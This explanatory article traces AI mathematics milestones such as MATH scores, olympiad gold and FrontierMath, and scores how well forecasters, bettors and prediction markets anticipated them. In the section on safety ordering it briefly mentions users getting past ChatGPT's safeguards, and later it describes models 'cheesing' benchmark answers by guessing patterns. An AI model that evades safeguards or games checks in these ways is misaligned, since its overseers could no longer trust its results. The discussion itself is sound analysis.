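# AI mathematics milestones and the forecasts they outran

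## What is a mathematics milestone, and how is a forecast of one judged?

A mathematics milestone is a stated achievement by an AI system that people can date once it happens, such as a gold medal score at a school olympiad or a proof of a famous conjecture. Since 2021, researchers, professional forecasters and online crowds have published forecasts of when AI would reach several of these milestones. Many arrived years earlier than forecast, including olympiad gold in 2025 and, in November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers. The record interests people who study forecasting and people who work on AI safety, because some plans for safe AI depend on machines being able to write proofs before they acquire more dangerous skills.

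### The ladder of milestones

The easiest milestones to judge involve contest problems with short answers. Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it immediately. But a correct answer doesn't show how the AI found it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) lists memorization, pattern-matching and shortcuts among the ways a model can reach a correct answer without sound reasoning.

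Olympiad problems require complete proofs, which human graders mark. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest, school students have nine hours over two days to solve six problems worth 42 points in all. When Google DeepMind (2024) tested its system on that year's problems, the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the output by the IMO's rules for awarding points. In remarks collected in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Alexander Wei of OpenAI estimated that top humans need about ten minutes for an AIME problem and about 100 minutes for an IMO problem.

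Research-level problem sets go beyond school methods and are far harder than the AIME, but they are scored in much the same way, by answers that a program can check. The best known is FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems) from the research group Epoch AI. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, describe unpublished problems that typically take specialists hours or days. Each answer is an exact integer or some other mathematical object, which a script compares with the known solution, and the chance of guessing it is less than 1%. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers run from undergraduate problems to ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's description of Tier 4 as 50 short research projects devised by professors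 and postdocs.

Publishable papers have no answer key. Specialists have to accept the AI's argument as correct, new and worth printing, and they have little time to check it. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, the mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026) contrasts FrontierMath, which has hundreds of problems, with First Proof, a project that works in batches of ten because people check the AI's proofs. Good research also takes longer. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the mathematician Daniel Litt compares its months or years with the hour and a half that an IMO contestant spends on a problem.

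Epoch AI has compiled about fifty unsolved problems, each with a program that can recognize a solution. Proposers and referees graded the problems in advance on a four-step scale from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* concedes that this design favors problems whose solution is a concrete object or an algorithm, and that AI may turn out to be especially good at those.

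Famous open problems are those that generations of mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. The standard list is the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and each carry a million-dollar prize. A solution to one is hard to mistake, but its date can be unclear. In September 2026, AI systems solved the problem on the list about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A machine-checked version existed by November, but a committee's review was expected to take more than a year. Anyone who forecasts the year of a solution has to say which of these stages counts.

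Machine-checked proof is the last step on the ladder, though it can accompany any of the others. For example, *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that performed at gold medal level on the 2025 IMO problems and wrote its solutions as formal proofs.

In a formal proof, the author writes every definition and step in a precise language, and a program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. Mathematicians have taken to Lean, a language that Leonardo de Moura launched in 2013. Its users share Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that later proofs can build on. If the code compiles, the theorem holds as stated. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how the Lean kernel, the core program that does the checking, verifies every output of Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof. An author who lacks a proof can write "sorry" in its place and still work rigorously on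 the consequences of an unproved conjecture. Writing formal proofs by hand is slow. By one account, a project at Imperial College London recruited a couple of hundred undergraduates every year to put the undergraduate curriculum into Lean, and they finished in 2023. The check also covers only the statement in the file, so if someone mistranslates a theorem from English into Lean, a correct proof of the mistranslated version will still compile.

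### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest forecast gives the probability of a milestone by a deadline, such as a 30% chance before the end of next year. Other forecasters give a median date, by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), a question on a public forecasting site, collects such dates from hundreds of people. Half of a good forecaster's events should happen before the median date, so an early event doesn't by itself make the forecast wrong. Metaculus also shows the spread of the crowd's forecast with a lower and an upper quartile, and over many questions about half of the events should happen between the two.

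A predicted score, such as 40% on a benchmark by next summer, is easy to compare with the real one as long as the benchmark stays the same. FrontierMath changed in 2026. An AI-assisted review in May flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) followed in June. According to the changelog, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the old set. A forecast from 2025 and a score from late 2026 therefore refer to different tests.

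The odds a bettor accepts indicate the minimum probability she assigns to an event. Someone who stakes $10 to win $90 breaks even on average if the event has a 10% chance, so taking the bet suggests she thinks the chance is higher than 10%, but not how much higher.

Prediction markets express forecasts as prices that change as people trade. A contract might pay a dollar if the event happens, and readers take a price of 30 cents as a probability of 30%. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, and Manifold uses play money. Prices are less reliable for distant events because few traders will tie up their money for years to correct them.

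### How the wording can settle the result

All of these forms depend on resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether and when an event counts as having happened. The IMO Grand Challenge was an early attempt to define olympiad gold for an AI, and its proposed rules required the AI to receive each problem in Lean and return a proof in Lean. Thaman (2025) quoted that rule in *gdm claims gold medal*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, on the day in 2025 when Google DeepMind announced a gold medal score for solutions in ordinary English. The score did not count under the rule. One participant suggested that the organizers might relax it, but Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that the intent had "absolutely" been to demand both formal proof and open-source methods.

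The AIMO Prize, a later competition funded by the trading firm XTX Markets, instead has the AI read the problems in the same format as human contestants and write solutions that experts can grade. Both definitions are reasonable, and a system can meet either one without meeting the other.

The same confusion affected prediction markets, whose rules differed on what counted as a gold medal. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* reproduces the terms of a Polymarket contract that would pay if "any AI" got olympiad gold by the end of 2025, with the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as the sources for deciding the outcome. The last trades listed there value "Yes" at a tenth of a cent, although two companies' systems had reached a gold medal score. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* used the same two sources. On Manifold, where users write their own rules, the entry for the mathematical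 olympiad in *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* resolved to "Yes". Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* resolved to "No" because the winning systems were not public before the contest.

Even a gold-medal score at the IMO is an imprecise milestone, because it depends on the test conditions. Terence Tao, a mathematician and former IMO gold medallist, pointed out that students who might miss a bronze under exam conditions could reliably reach gold if they had several days per problem, computer algebra, or a team leader who submitted only the best of six attempts. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that his organization could not validate the AI companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether people had helped.

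Careful bettors deal with some of these problems in advance. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet on terms similar to those on Metaculus, but without the open-source condition and with a third person named to settle any dispute. Exchanges with far more at stake have handled disputes less consistently. Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) describes one over whether Cardi B's dancing at the Super Bowl was a "performance". Polymarket ruled that it was, while Kalshi in effect gave refunds.

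A market price is therefore a forecast of the ruling that settles the market. That ruling may not match the event a reader has in mind, so a trader can be wrong about AI and still make money.

### Measuring surprise

Surprisal measures how much an outcome should have surprised a forecaster. If she gave the outcome probability p, its surprisal is log2(1/p) bits. Suppose Ana gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving by a deadline and Ben gives it 50%. If it arrives in time, Ana's surprisal is log2(20), about 4.3 bits, and Ben's is log2(2), or 1 bit. If it doesn't, Ana's is about 0.07 bits and Ben's is again 1 bit. The 3.3-bit gap in the first case means that Ben gave the outcome ten times the probability Ana did. An observer who trusted them equally beforehand should now, on this evidence alone, give Ben ten times Ana's weight.

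That is real evidence, but it does not show that Ana is badly calibrated. Good calibration means that the events she calls 5% likely happen about 5% of the time, which a single event cannot establish or rule out. Suppose she makes twenty such forecasts about unrelated matters, and 5% is the right probability for each. The chance that at least one of the twenty events happens is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If five or more happened, there would be good reason to doubt her forecasts, because that would occur in only about one in 400 such sets of twenty.

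Public reputations are not based on this arithmetic. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*, reported that a single misread primary election had damaged Polymarket and Kalshi's reputation for being nearly infallible. A fairer test uses many questions and a baseline. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 participants, including subject experts and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the participants on the 38 questions that had resolved and compares them with two mechanical rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend.

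Ana's example depends heavily on the word "unrelated". Olympiad medals, benchmark scores and solutions to open problems all depend on how fast AI improves, so one wrong belief about that speed will produce several surprises. Ten milestones reached earlier than forecast may therefore reflect far fewer than ten separate errors.

### The ordering question

Early skill at proof would matter a great deal to one AI safety proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that tests alone cannot give strong assurance, because testers can miss a serious failure. They note that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though evaluators had examined it for several months. They propose giving an AI system a quantitative guarantee instead. The guarantee is based on a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects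 its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The strongest result would be a formal proof that others can check, and a weaker one would be an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

A proof of that sort about a capable AI system would probably be far longer than an undergraduate curriculum in Lean, so whether the proposal succeeds depends partly on when AI can write such proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to cover every future effect that bears on safety. Skill at proving theorems does not show what the model has left out, or whether "harm" in the specification means what people mean by it, which is the problem of the mistranslated theorem on a larger scale.

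Timing matters because AI's other abilities are growing too. Agentic skill is the ability to carry out long tasks, such as software projects, with tools and little supervision. A dangerous capability is one that could enable severe harm, chiefly in cyberattack, biological weapons or automated AI research. Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees become increasingly critical from the third level of a scale they borrow from the AI company Anthropic. That level covers systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy.

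The ordering question is whether the AI skills needed to prove systems safe arrive before the skills that make AI dangerous. The size of forecasters' errors does not determine the order. Suppose forecasters expected proof-writing AI in 2040 and AI able to break into well-defended networks in 2030, but the first arrived in 2030 and the second in 2028. Proof-writing AI would have arrived ten years early and hacking AI only two years early, but hacking AI would still have arrived first.

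## How did forecasts of AI in school mathematics competitions turn out?

Some of the earliest forecasts concern MATH, a dataset of short-answer contest problems that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, released with his group in 2021. Forecasts of olympiad gold soon followed. AI mostly beat both sets of forecasts, though a few forecasters came close and Steinhardt once predicted slightly more progress than occurred.

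### The MATH dataset

Alexander Wei estimates that top humans need about a minute to solve a MATH problem and about ten minutes to solve an AIME problem. But in 2021 the best AI model got only 6.9% of the MATH problems right, and at least one person told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

In August 2021 Steinhardt opened a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score on MATH and three other benchmarks on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. They entered probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check whether a result fell inside the range they had thought plausible. For MATH, their combined forecast was 12.7% for June 2022 and over 50% for June 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high because he thought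 most humans would score below 50%.

Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in a paper published on June 30, 2022, the day the first forecasts came due. AI had made roughly four years of expected progress in one year. The timing was a coincidence, and if the paper had appeared a day later, the 2022 forecast would have looked far more accurate even though the forecasters would have understood AI no better.

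Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which might have made the forecasters look more confident than they were. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought the limit could have mattered for one of the other benchmarks, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without it. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, whose members used a tool without the limit. Minerva's score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for the best MATH score in 2026.

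In 2021 Wei, then Steinhardt's doctoral student, predicted a MATH score of 30% by July 2025, a more skeptical forecast than the Hypermind crowd's. He recalled this prediction in a July 2025 announcement about a model he had helped build. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces the announcement.

Steinhardt's own forecasts, registered in July 2022, did much better. The best score a year later was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had expected slightly more progress than there was. The Metaculus crowd had expected a little more than he did. Steinhardt had published his reasoning as a list of possible improvements, such as larger models and better ways of making models work in steps. He expected only some of them to happen, and most did, but he forgot that larger models would also train on more data.

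The dataset's rules kept the 2023 score down somewhat. They excluded calculators because a model with a programming tool can solve many AIME problems by trying all thousand possible answers. GPT-4 reached 84.3% with such a tool in a paper from August 2023, but the rules would have excluded that result even if it had appeared in time.

In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus users to forecast the best result before 2025. The crowd's final forecast was 95%, and the answer was 94.8%. This close match is weak evidence of forecasting skill because the question stayed open until January 1, 2025, when anyone could look up the leading scores.

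Matthew Barnett, who wrote that question, had a public bet that depended partly on MATH. After Minerva, he lowered his estimated chance of winning by 2026 to about 50%, but he argued that people were drawing the wrong lesson. He thought MATH was surprisingly easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. He had downloaded the dataset and found that a large part of it was routine calculation, some of it easy enough for the Wolfram Alpha website. The 6.9% score came from a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and nobody had fine-tuned anything larger. Forecasters had therefore started from a figure that was a poor guide to the best models of 2021.

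Another participant replied that this was still a reason to expect faster progress, because if existing models could already do much of MATH with better training and prompts, people had been underestimating them. The best score on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had also risen suddenly, from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper.

Barnett's explanation works best for the first year. A model could plausibly get from 7% to 50% by solving the easier problems, but reaching 94.8% required solving most of the hard ones too. Many forecasters who knew about Minerva by late 2022 still underestimated progress over the next two years.

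### Christiano and Yudkowsky on olympiad gold

After Minerva's result, one reader of Steinhardt's review was surprised that Metaculus's forecast date for IMO gold had hardly moved. The small shift made some sense, because MATH checks only the final answer, while the IMO requires proofs.

The best-known forecasts of olympiad gold came from Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who had been arguing about how abruptly AI would improve. They looked for a disagreement that would soon be resolved, and in November 2021 they found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano, who had competed in the 2008 IMO, first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate after looking up old problems and medal thresholds.

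Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes the forecasts of Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano gave 8% to an AI built before the contest winning gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025, and 4% to an AI solving "the single hardest problem" at one of them. Yudkowsky gave "at least 16%" to an AI meeting the IMO Grand Challenge. When he saw that the challenge required developers to release their system publicly before the contest, he called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and restated his forecast as more than 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano summarized the disagreement as under 8% versus over 16%.

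Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed to score their forecasts in bits, treating them as exactly 8% and 16%. If an AI won gold, Christiano's surprisal would be log2(1/0.08), or 3.64 bits, and Yudkowsky's would be log2(1/0.16), or 2.64 bits. Yudkowsky would gain the difference, exactly 1 bit, and an observer who had trusted them equally would then give him twice Christiano's weight. If no AI won gold, an outcome to which they had given 92% and 84%, Christiano would gain log2(0.92/0.84), about 0.13 bits, and the same observer would give him about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight.

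The unequal stakes were fair. By their own estimates, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, and Christiano could expect to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits. Christiano also invited Yudkowsky to name a higher probability, which would have increased his gain if he was right. At 32%, he would have gained 2 bits from a gold. Yudkowsky, who won the exchange, stayed at 16%, so he too thought gold by 2025 was unlikely.

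One commenter thought that doubling the weight given to anyone's views was far too much, because neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed.

Another commenter, who had served on the jury of a contest harder than the IMO, objected to the ratio between Christiano's two forecasts. He thought gold was much more likely than a solution to the hardest problem, because a machine could grind through most geometry and many equations without deep insight. In his example, the 2015 IMO paper, the five easiest problems were two in geometry, two involving equations and an easy one in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. He wrote that a specialized program might score 35 on that paper but have no hope on problem 6, which was also combinatorics. In 2025, AI systems scored exactly 35 and missed problem 6, again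 in combinatorics, although they were language models rather than the specialized program he had in mind.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, so its participants could take Minerva into account. They forecast once on their own, then debated with one another and forecast again. The organizers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, barely above the score Minerva had just achieved. By the final round, the domain experts' median forecast was 80%.

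Four of the tournament's AI questions have known answers. They concern MATH, the IMO, MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge from high school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (a reading comprehension test on long texts). The table lists the probability each group gave to the actual outcome, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports it, with the surprisal in brackets.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
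|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
| MMLU | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
| QuALITY | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |
| IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Olympiad gold surprised both groups most. The experts had given it an 8.6% chance, almost the same as Christiano's 8%, while the superforecasters had given it 2.3%. Christiano would have beaten the superforecasters by about 1.8 bits on a logarithmic score, although he is known for losing this bet.

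The superforecasters did worse than the experts on all four questions, but not in the tournament as a whole. Over the 38 questions with known answers, the gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Participants also sometimes overestimated technological progress. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

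One of the tournament's open questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The four results above are a weak reason to lean toward the experts here, since all four depended on the same few years of progress in language models.

### What happened in 2024, and what people expected of 2025

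Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the 2024 IMO, enough for a silver medal. The prover AlphaProof solved three and a specialized geometry program solved the other. The systems took up to three days on a problem, far longer than contestants have. The result was still close to gold, since four complete solutions had been enough for a gold medal in three of the previous ten years, according to Epoch AI.

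AlphaProof solved problem 6, which almost none of the contestants did. This was not the event to which Christiano had given 4%, because of how he defined the hardest problem. He normally counted problem 6 as the hardest, but if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, he counted problem 3, because he expected algebra to be easier for machines than for people. The 2024 paper had this arrangement, and AlphaProof failed to solve problem 3. Its proof of problem 6 also supported his expectation, since it applied the given equation repeatedly in the kind of long case-by-case analysis that no human would want to write.

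On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, one trader pushed the probability of an AI winning IMO gold by 2025 down from 58% to 40% in early 2022, so the market was well above both Christiano and Yudkowsky from the start. The probability was about 69% when news of the silver medal got out, and early in 2025 it jumped to 85%, to traders' amazement. In March, however, researchers gave the leading language models the problems of the USAMO, the American contest that helps select the country's IMO team, and none scored above 5%. By July 12, three days before the first IMO paper, the probability was down to 45%. A gold medal would then have a surprisal of 1.15 bits, about the same as a coin landing heads.

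Another market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, had stricter rules and allowed a month for results. It stood at 77% in the spring, and at 69% and 52% at other times before the contest. Traders were much less confident in models that had already been published, and on July 4 they put the chance that one would reach gold at 12% in Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*.

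Greg Burnham of Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google published a result for it at all. He gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, which he expected to mean bronze or silver. He gave only a 5% chance that a language model would find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, usually the hardest on the paper, but wrote that this might happen the following year.

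In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei recalled that a colleague asked him during his first week at OpenAI when a model would win gold at the IMO. Even as an insider, he thought it "really unlikely in 2025".

### The 2025 result

On July 19, 2025, Wei announced that an experimental OpenAI language model had solved problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 out of 42. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had solved the same five problems and earned the same score. Both systems wrote their proofs in English within the contestants' time limits. The score was just enough for gold, which 67 of the 630 contestants won, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

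The two scores differed in authority. Google had entered the competition officially, and its statement, carried by the newspaper Dawn, quoted the IMO's president confirming the 35 points and calling the solutions "astonishing in many respects". OpenAI had not entered, and three former IMO medallists graded its proofs for the company.

At the IMO, the host's "coordinators" grade the proofs using a marking scheme fixed before the exam. Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, was a coordinator in 2024 and 2025 and describes the process in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, written under his online name, vEnhance (2025). A clean proof along expected lines takes little time to mark, as *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains, but for a messy or unusual one the coordinators have to decide how large each gap is. OpenAI's proofs were in an odd, clipped style, and its score was exactly on the gold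 threshold, so losing one point would have meant silver. However, OpenAI published the proofs, so anyone could check them. Any doubt about OpenAI's score hardly matters for the forecasts, because Google's official score was enough by itself.

### How the bets and markets resolved

Before the contest, Christiano posted rules for conceding. The AI had to exist before July 15, and its operators had to have chosen a version by then. It had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours and produce one final proof per problem, in English or a formal language. Partial credit would not count, and a company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. The July results met these terms, so Yudkowsky gets his bit. The Manifold price reached 93% within hours of OpenAI's announcement.

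No AI solved problem 6 in 2025, so the event Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen in any of the four years. That result favored him, but he got no credit for it in the scoring because Yudkowsky had named no probability for the event.

Shortly before the contest, Christiano wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his 2021 expectations. He had pictured a theorem prover winning gold in a year when the problems happened to suit it, and had thought it very unlikely that a language model could do hard combinatorics.

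Traders had spent much of the spring arguing about the deadline. Christiano had written of an AI "built before the IMO", Yudkowsky of a capability existing "by end of 2025". One trader on Manifold pointed out that solutions appear on the web a day after each paper, so any model from late 2025 would probably have been trained on them, whatever its developers claimed to have filtered out. The market would resolve "Yes" if either man acknowledged success, which made a doubtful "Yes" more likely than a doubtful "No". Others wanted to test new models on the 2024 paper immediately, but Christiano said he would judge only on the 2025 contest. He added that he would have given 10% instead of 8% if developers had had until December to attempt the 2025 problems. The result came so soon after the contest that the choice of deadline didn't affect the outcome.

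For a time, Manifold also ran a copy of this market with prizes redeemable for cash. When a trader asked why the copy had closed, someone on Manifold answered that the resolution criteria were "not really good enough" for such a market.

The open-source rule changed outcomes. Later in 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a gold-level model that anyone could download, but it came too late for the Grand Challenge, which required release before the contest. Yudkowsky had seen the problem four years earlier and removed the condition from his forecast. Traders on the real-money exchanges could not do the same, because their contracts relied on the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize. According to Struct, 929 traders had traded about $1 million on Polymarket's contract, where "Yes" ended up almost worthless. Kalshi's contract had a volume of about $88,000.

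Another dispute was about what a model can do with help. The creator of the market on publicly accessible AI ruled "No" because no such model came close to gold in tests by MathArena, a project that gives new contest problems to published models. A UCLA professor then reported getting a gold-level result from one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by running it inside a program that organized its work. The market's creator suspected that people who build such a program after the contest let their knowledge of the solutions influence it. He promised "Yes" bettors twice their lost winnings if the same method and models got gold or close to it in 2026, which he considered extraordinarily unlikely. The 2026 contest is a better test than arguing about the 2025 problems, because nobody could tune the method to problems that did not yet exist.

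### Did the 2025 paper reveal anything new?

In Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Burnham argued that the excitement was misplaced because five of the exam's problems were too easy to show anything new and the sixth was too hard. He relied on ratings by Evan Chen, who scores olympiad problems on a difficulty scale called MOHS. A rating of 5 is easy by IMO standards, and Chen calls problems rated 50 "brutal".

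| Problem | Field | Rating | What the two systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it with pages of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Ground through it |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved it the way people do |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved it the way people do |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved it the way people do |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not find the answer |

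An IMO paper normally has two hard problems. Since 2000, only one other paper had five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems had reached 50. AI had already solved problems rated above 25. Google announced in May 2025 that Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30, and the problem 6 that AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. So their results on this paper put the new systems somewhere between 25 and 50, where Burnham would have placed them anyway.

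Problem 3 shows what he meant by easy. It concerns functions f from the positive whole numbers to themselves such that f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for every a and b. An obvious first step is to set a and b both equal to n. Then f(n) divides n^n − f(n)^f(n), and since it also divides the second term, it must divide n^n. Next, the solver shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the second case, suppose that an odd prime r divides some f(n). Setting a = n and b = r shows that f(n), and therefore r, divides r^n − 1, which is impossible because r divides r^n. So f(n) is always a power of 2, and a little more work shows that it is at most 4n. The natural substitution works at each stage, and both AI systems took this route.

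Problem 6 cannot be solved that way. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2,025-by-2,025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The naive answer is 4,048, but the correct answer is 2,112. The AI systems did not find it, let alone prove that no smaller number would work.

The ratings support Burnham's claim about the hardest problems that AI could solve. They are a weaker guide to how hard the other problems were for AI, because Chen rates difficulty for people. Problem 1 was the easiest on the paper, with a rating of 5, but none of the published models that MathArena tested solved it, so getting full marks on it showed something new about AI. Contestants see at a glance that one line must run along a side of a triangle of points, and that removing it leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. The language models seem to lack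 that spatial sense, and the two winning systems needed paragraphs of algebra to reach the same conclusion.

The systems were also more reliable than earlier ones, which Burnham acknowledged as a real accomplishment. Each submitted only one proof per problem, so any error would count against it. A system with an independent 90% chance of solving each of five problems would solve all five only 59% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best published model in MathArena's test, was less reliable. With four tries at each problem, and 32 drafts to choose from on each try, it solved problem 3 and got partial credit on problems 4 and 5.

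Burnham's own forecasts are also in tension with his verdict. He had given a 5% chance to a language model showing creativity or solving problem 3 or 6, and two language models solved problem 3. He had meant a hard problem, and this one was of medium difficulty, but by the forecast's wording the result was a surprise of more than 4 bits. His 60% forecast came true with two problems to spare. His 70% forecast for AlphaProof couldn't be tested because Google entered a language model instead. The result could confirm his view of the hardest problems within reach and still be better than he expected, and the bets and markets were about the medal.

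### The 2026 olympiad

The next contest came much closer to the test that Burnham had wanted. It took place in Shanghai from July 10 to 20, 2026, with 666 contestants from 117 teams, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). People found it harder than the 2025 paper, and the gold cutoff fell from 35 points to 29, according to IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026). One six-member team, which included two gold medallists, scored a total of 3 out of 42 points on problem 6. Seven contestants had perfect scores.

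AI systems also had perfect scores. Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote, announced that its model dots-note-3.0 had scored 42 out of 42, and Huawei announced the same for its system Celia. Chen (2026) described dots-note-3.0 as the lightest model in its family, with two larger versions, in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. After the contestants had sat the exam, the companies received the problems and had to return their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said it had allowed no human intervention and had sent its solutions to the IMO's organizers for grading, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Of the two AI scores that made headlines in 2025, only Google's had come with the organizers' approval.

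Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the same paper to four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported that each earned a perfect score of 42 points. He ran these tests himself and the IMO did not grade them, but they suggest that a perfect score was no longer limited to one system. A year earlier, the best AI had been unable to find the answer to that year's problem 6.

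Polymarket's contract for 2026 required only a gold medal, and "Yes" cost 82 cents in June, according to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. Just 99 people had traded it, for about $6,000 in total. The price seems low given that AI had already reached a gold medal score in 2025, probably in part because traders were unsure how the contract would be ruled on. It named the same two sources as the 2025 contract, whose "Yes" holders had ended up with almost nothing.

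## Did forecasters foresee scores on research-level problem sets?

Forecasters predicted the best FrontierMath score of 2025 almost exactly but underestimated scores in 2026. Errors found in 42% of the benchmark's problems partly explain both results. Forecasts about First Proof, a 2026 test on unpublished research problems, were less formal. Public models did about as well as one mathematician expected, but AI companies' unreleased models did better.

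### How FrontierMath works

FrontierMath originally had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and the rest at research level.

A model can run Python code while it works on a problem, and it submits its answer as a short Python function. Epoch AI limits each attempt to a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, this limit was raised tenfold in November 2025 because models kept reaching it, so scores from before and after that date come from slightly different tests.

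A model is very unlikely to answer a FrontierMath problem correctly by blind luck, but it could plausibly do so with an educated guess. It might work out a few small cases, notice a pattern and submit the number that fits. A correct number counts even though the model has proved nothing. Researchers call this "cheesing" a problem, and it makes a FrontierMath score weaker evidence of skill at proof than an olympiad score.

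OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems, including 28 of the 48 private ones in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's own results, but it doesn't affect the highest scores in the table below, which an Anthropic model achieved.

### From 2% to 87%

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, it tested six leading language models, and the best solved less than 2% of the problems. Terence Tao expected that AI would not solve the hardest problems for at least several years.

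Weeks later, OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The highest score Epoch AI measured for o3 was 18.7%. OpenAI may have used more computing power or a better program around the model. It also tested o3 on 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a different selection of 290.

| Date | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | under 2% | not yet released |
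| December 2024 | about 25% (OpenAI's figure) | not yet released |
| October 2025 | | 13% |
| December 2025 | 40.7% | 18.8% |
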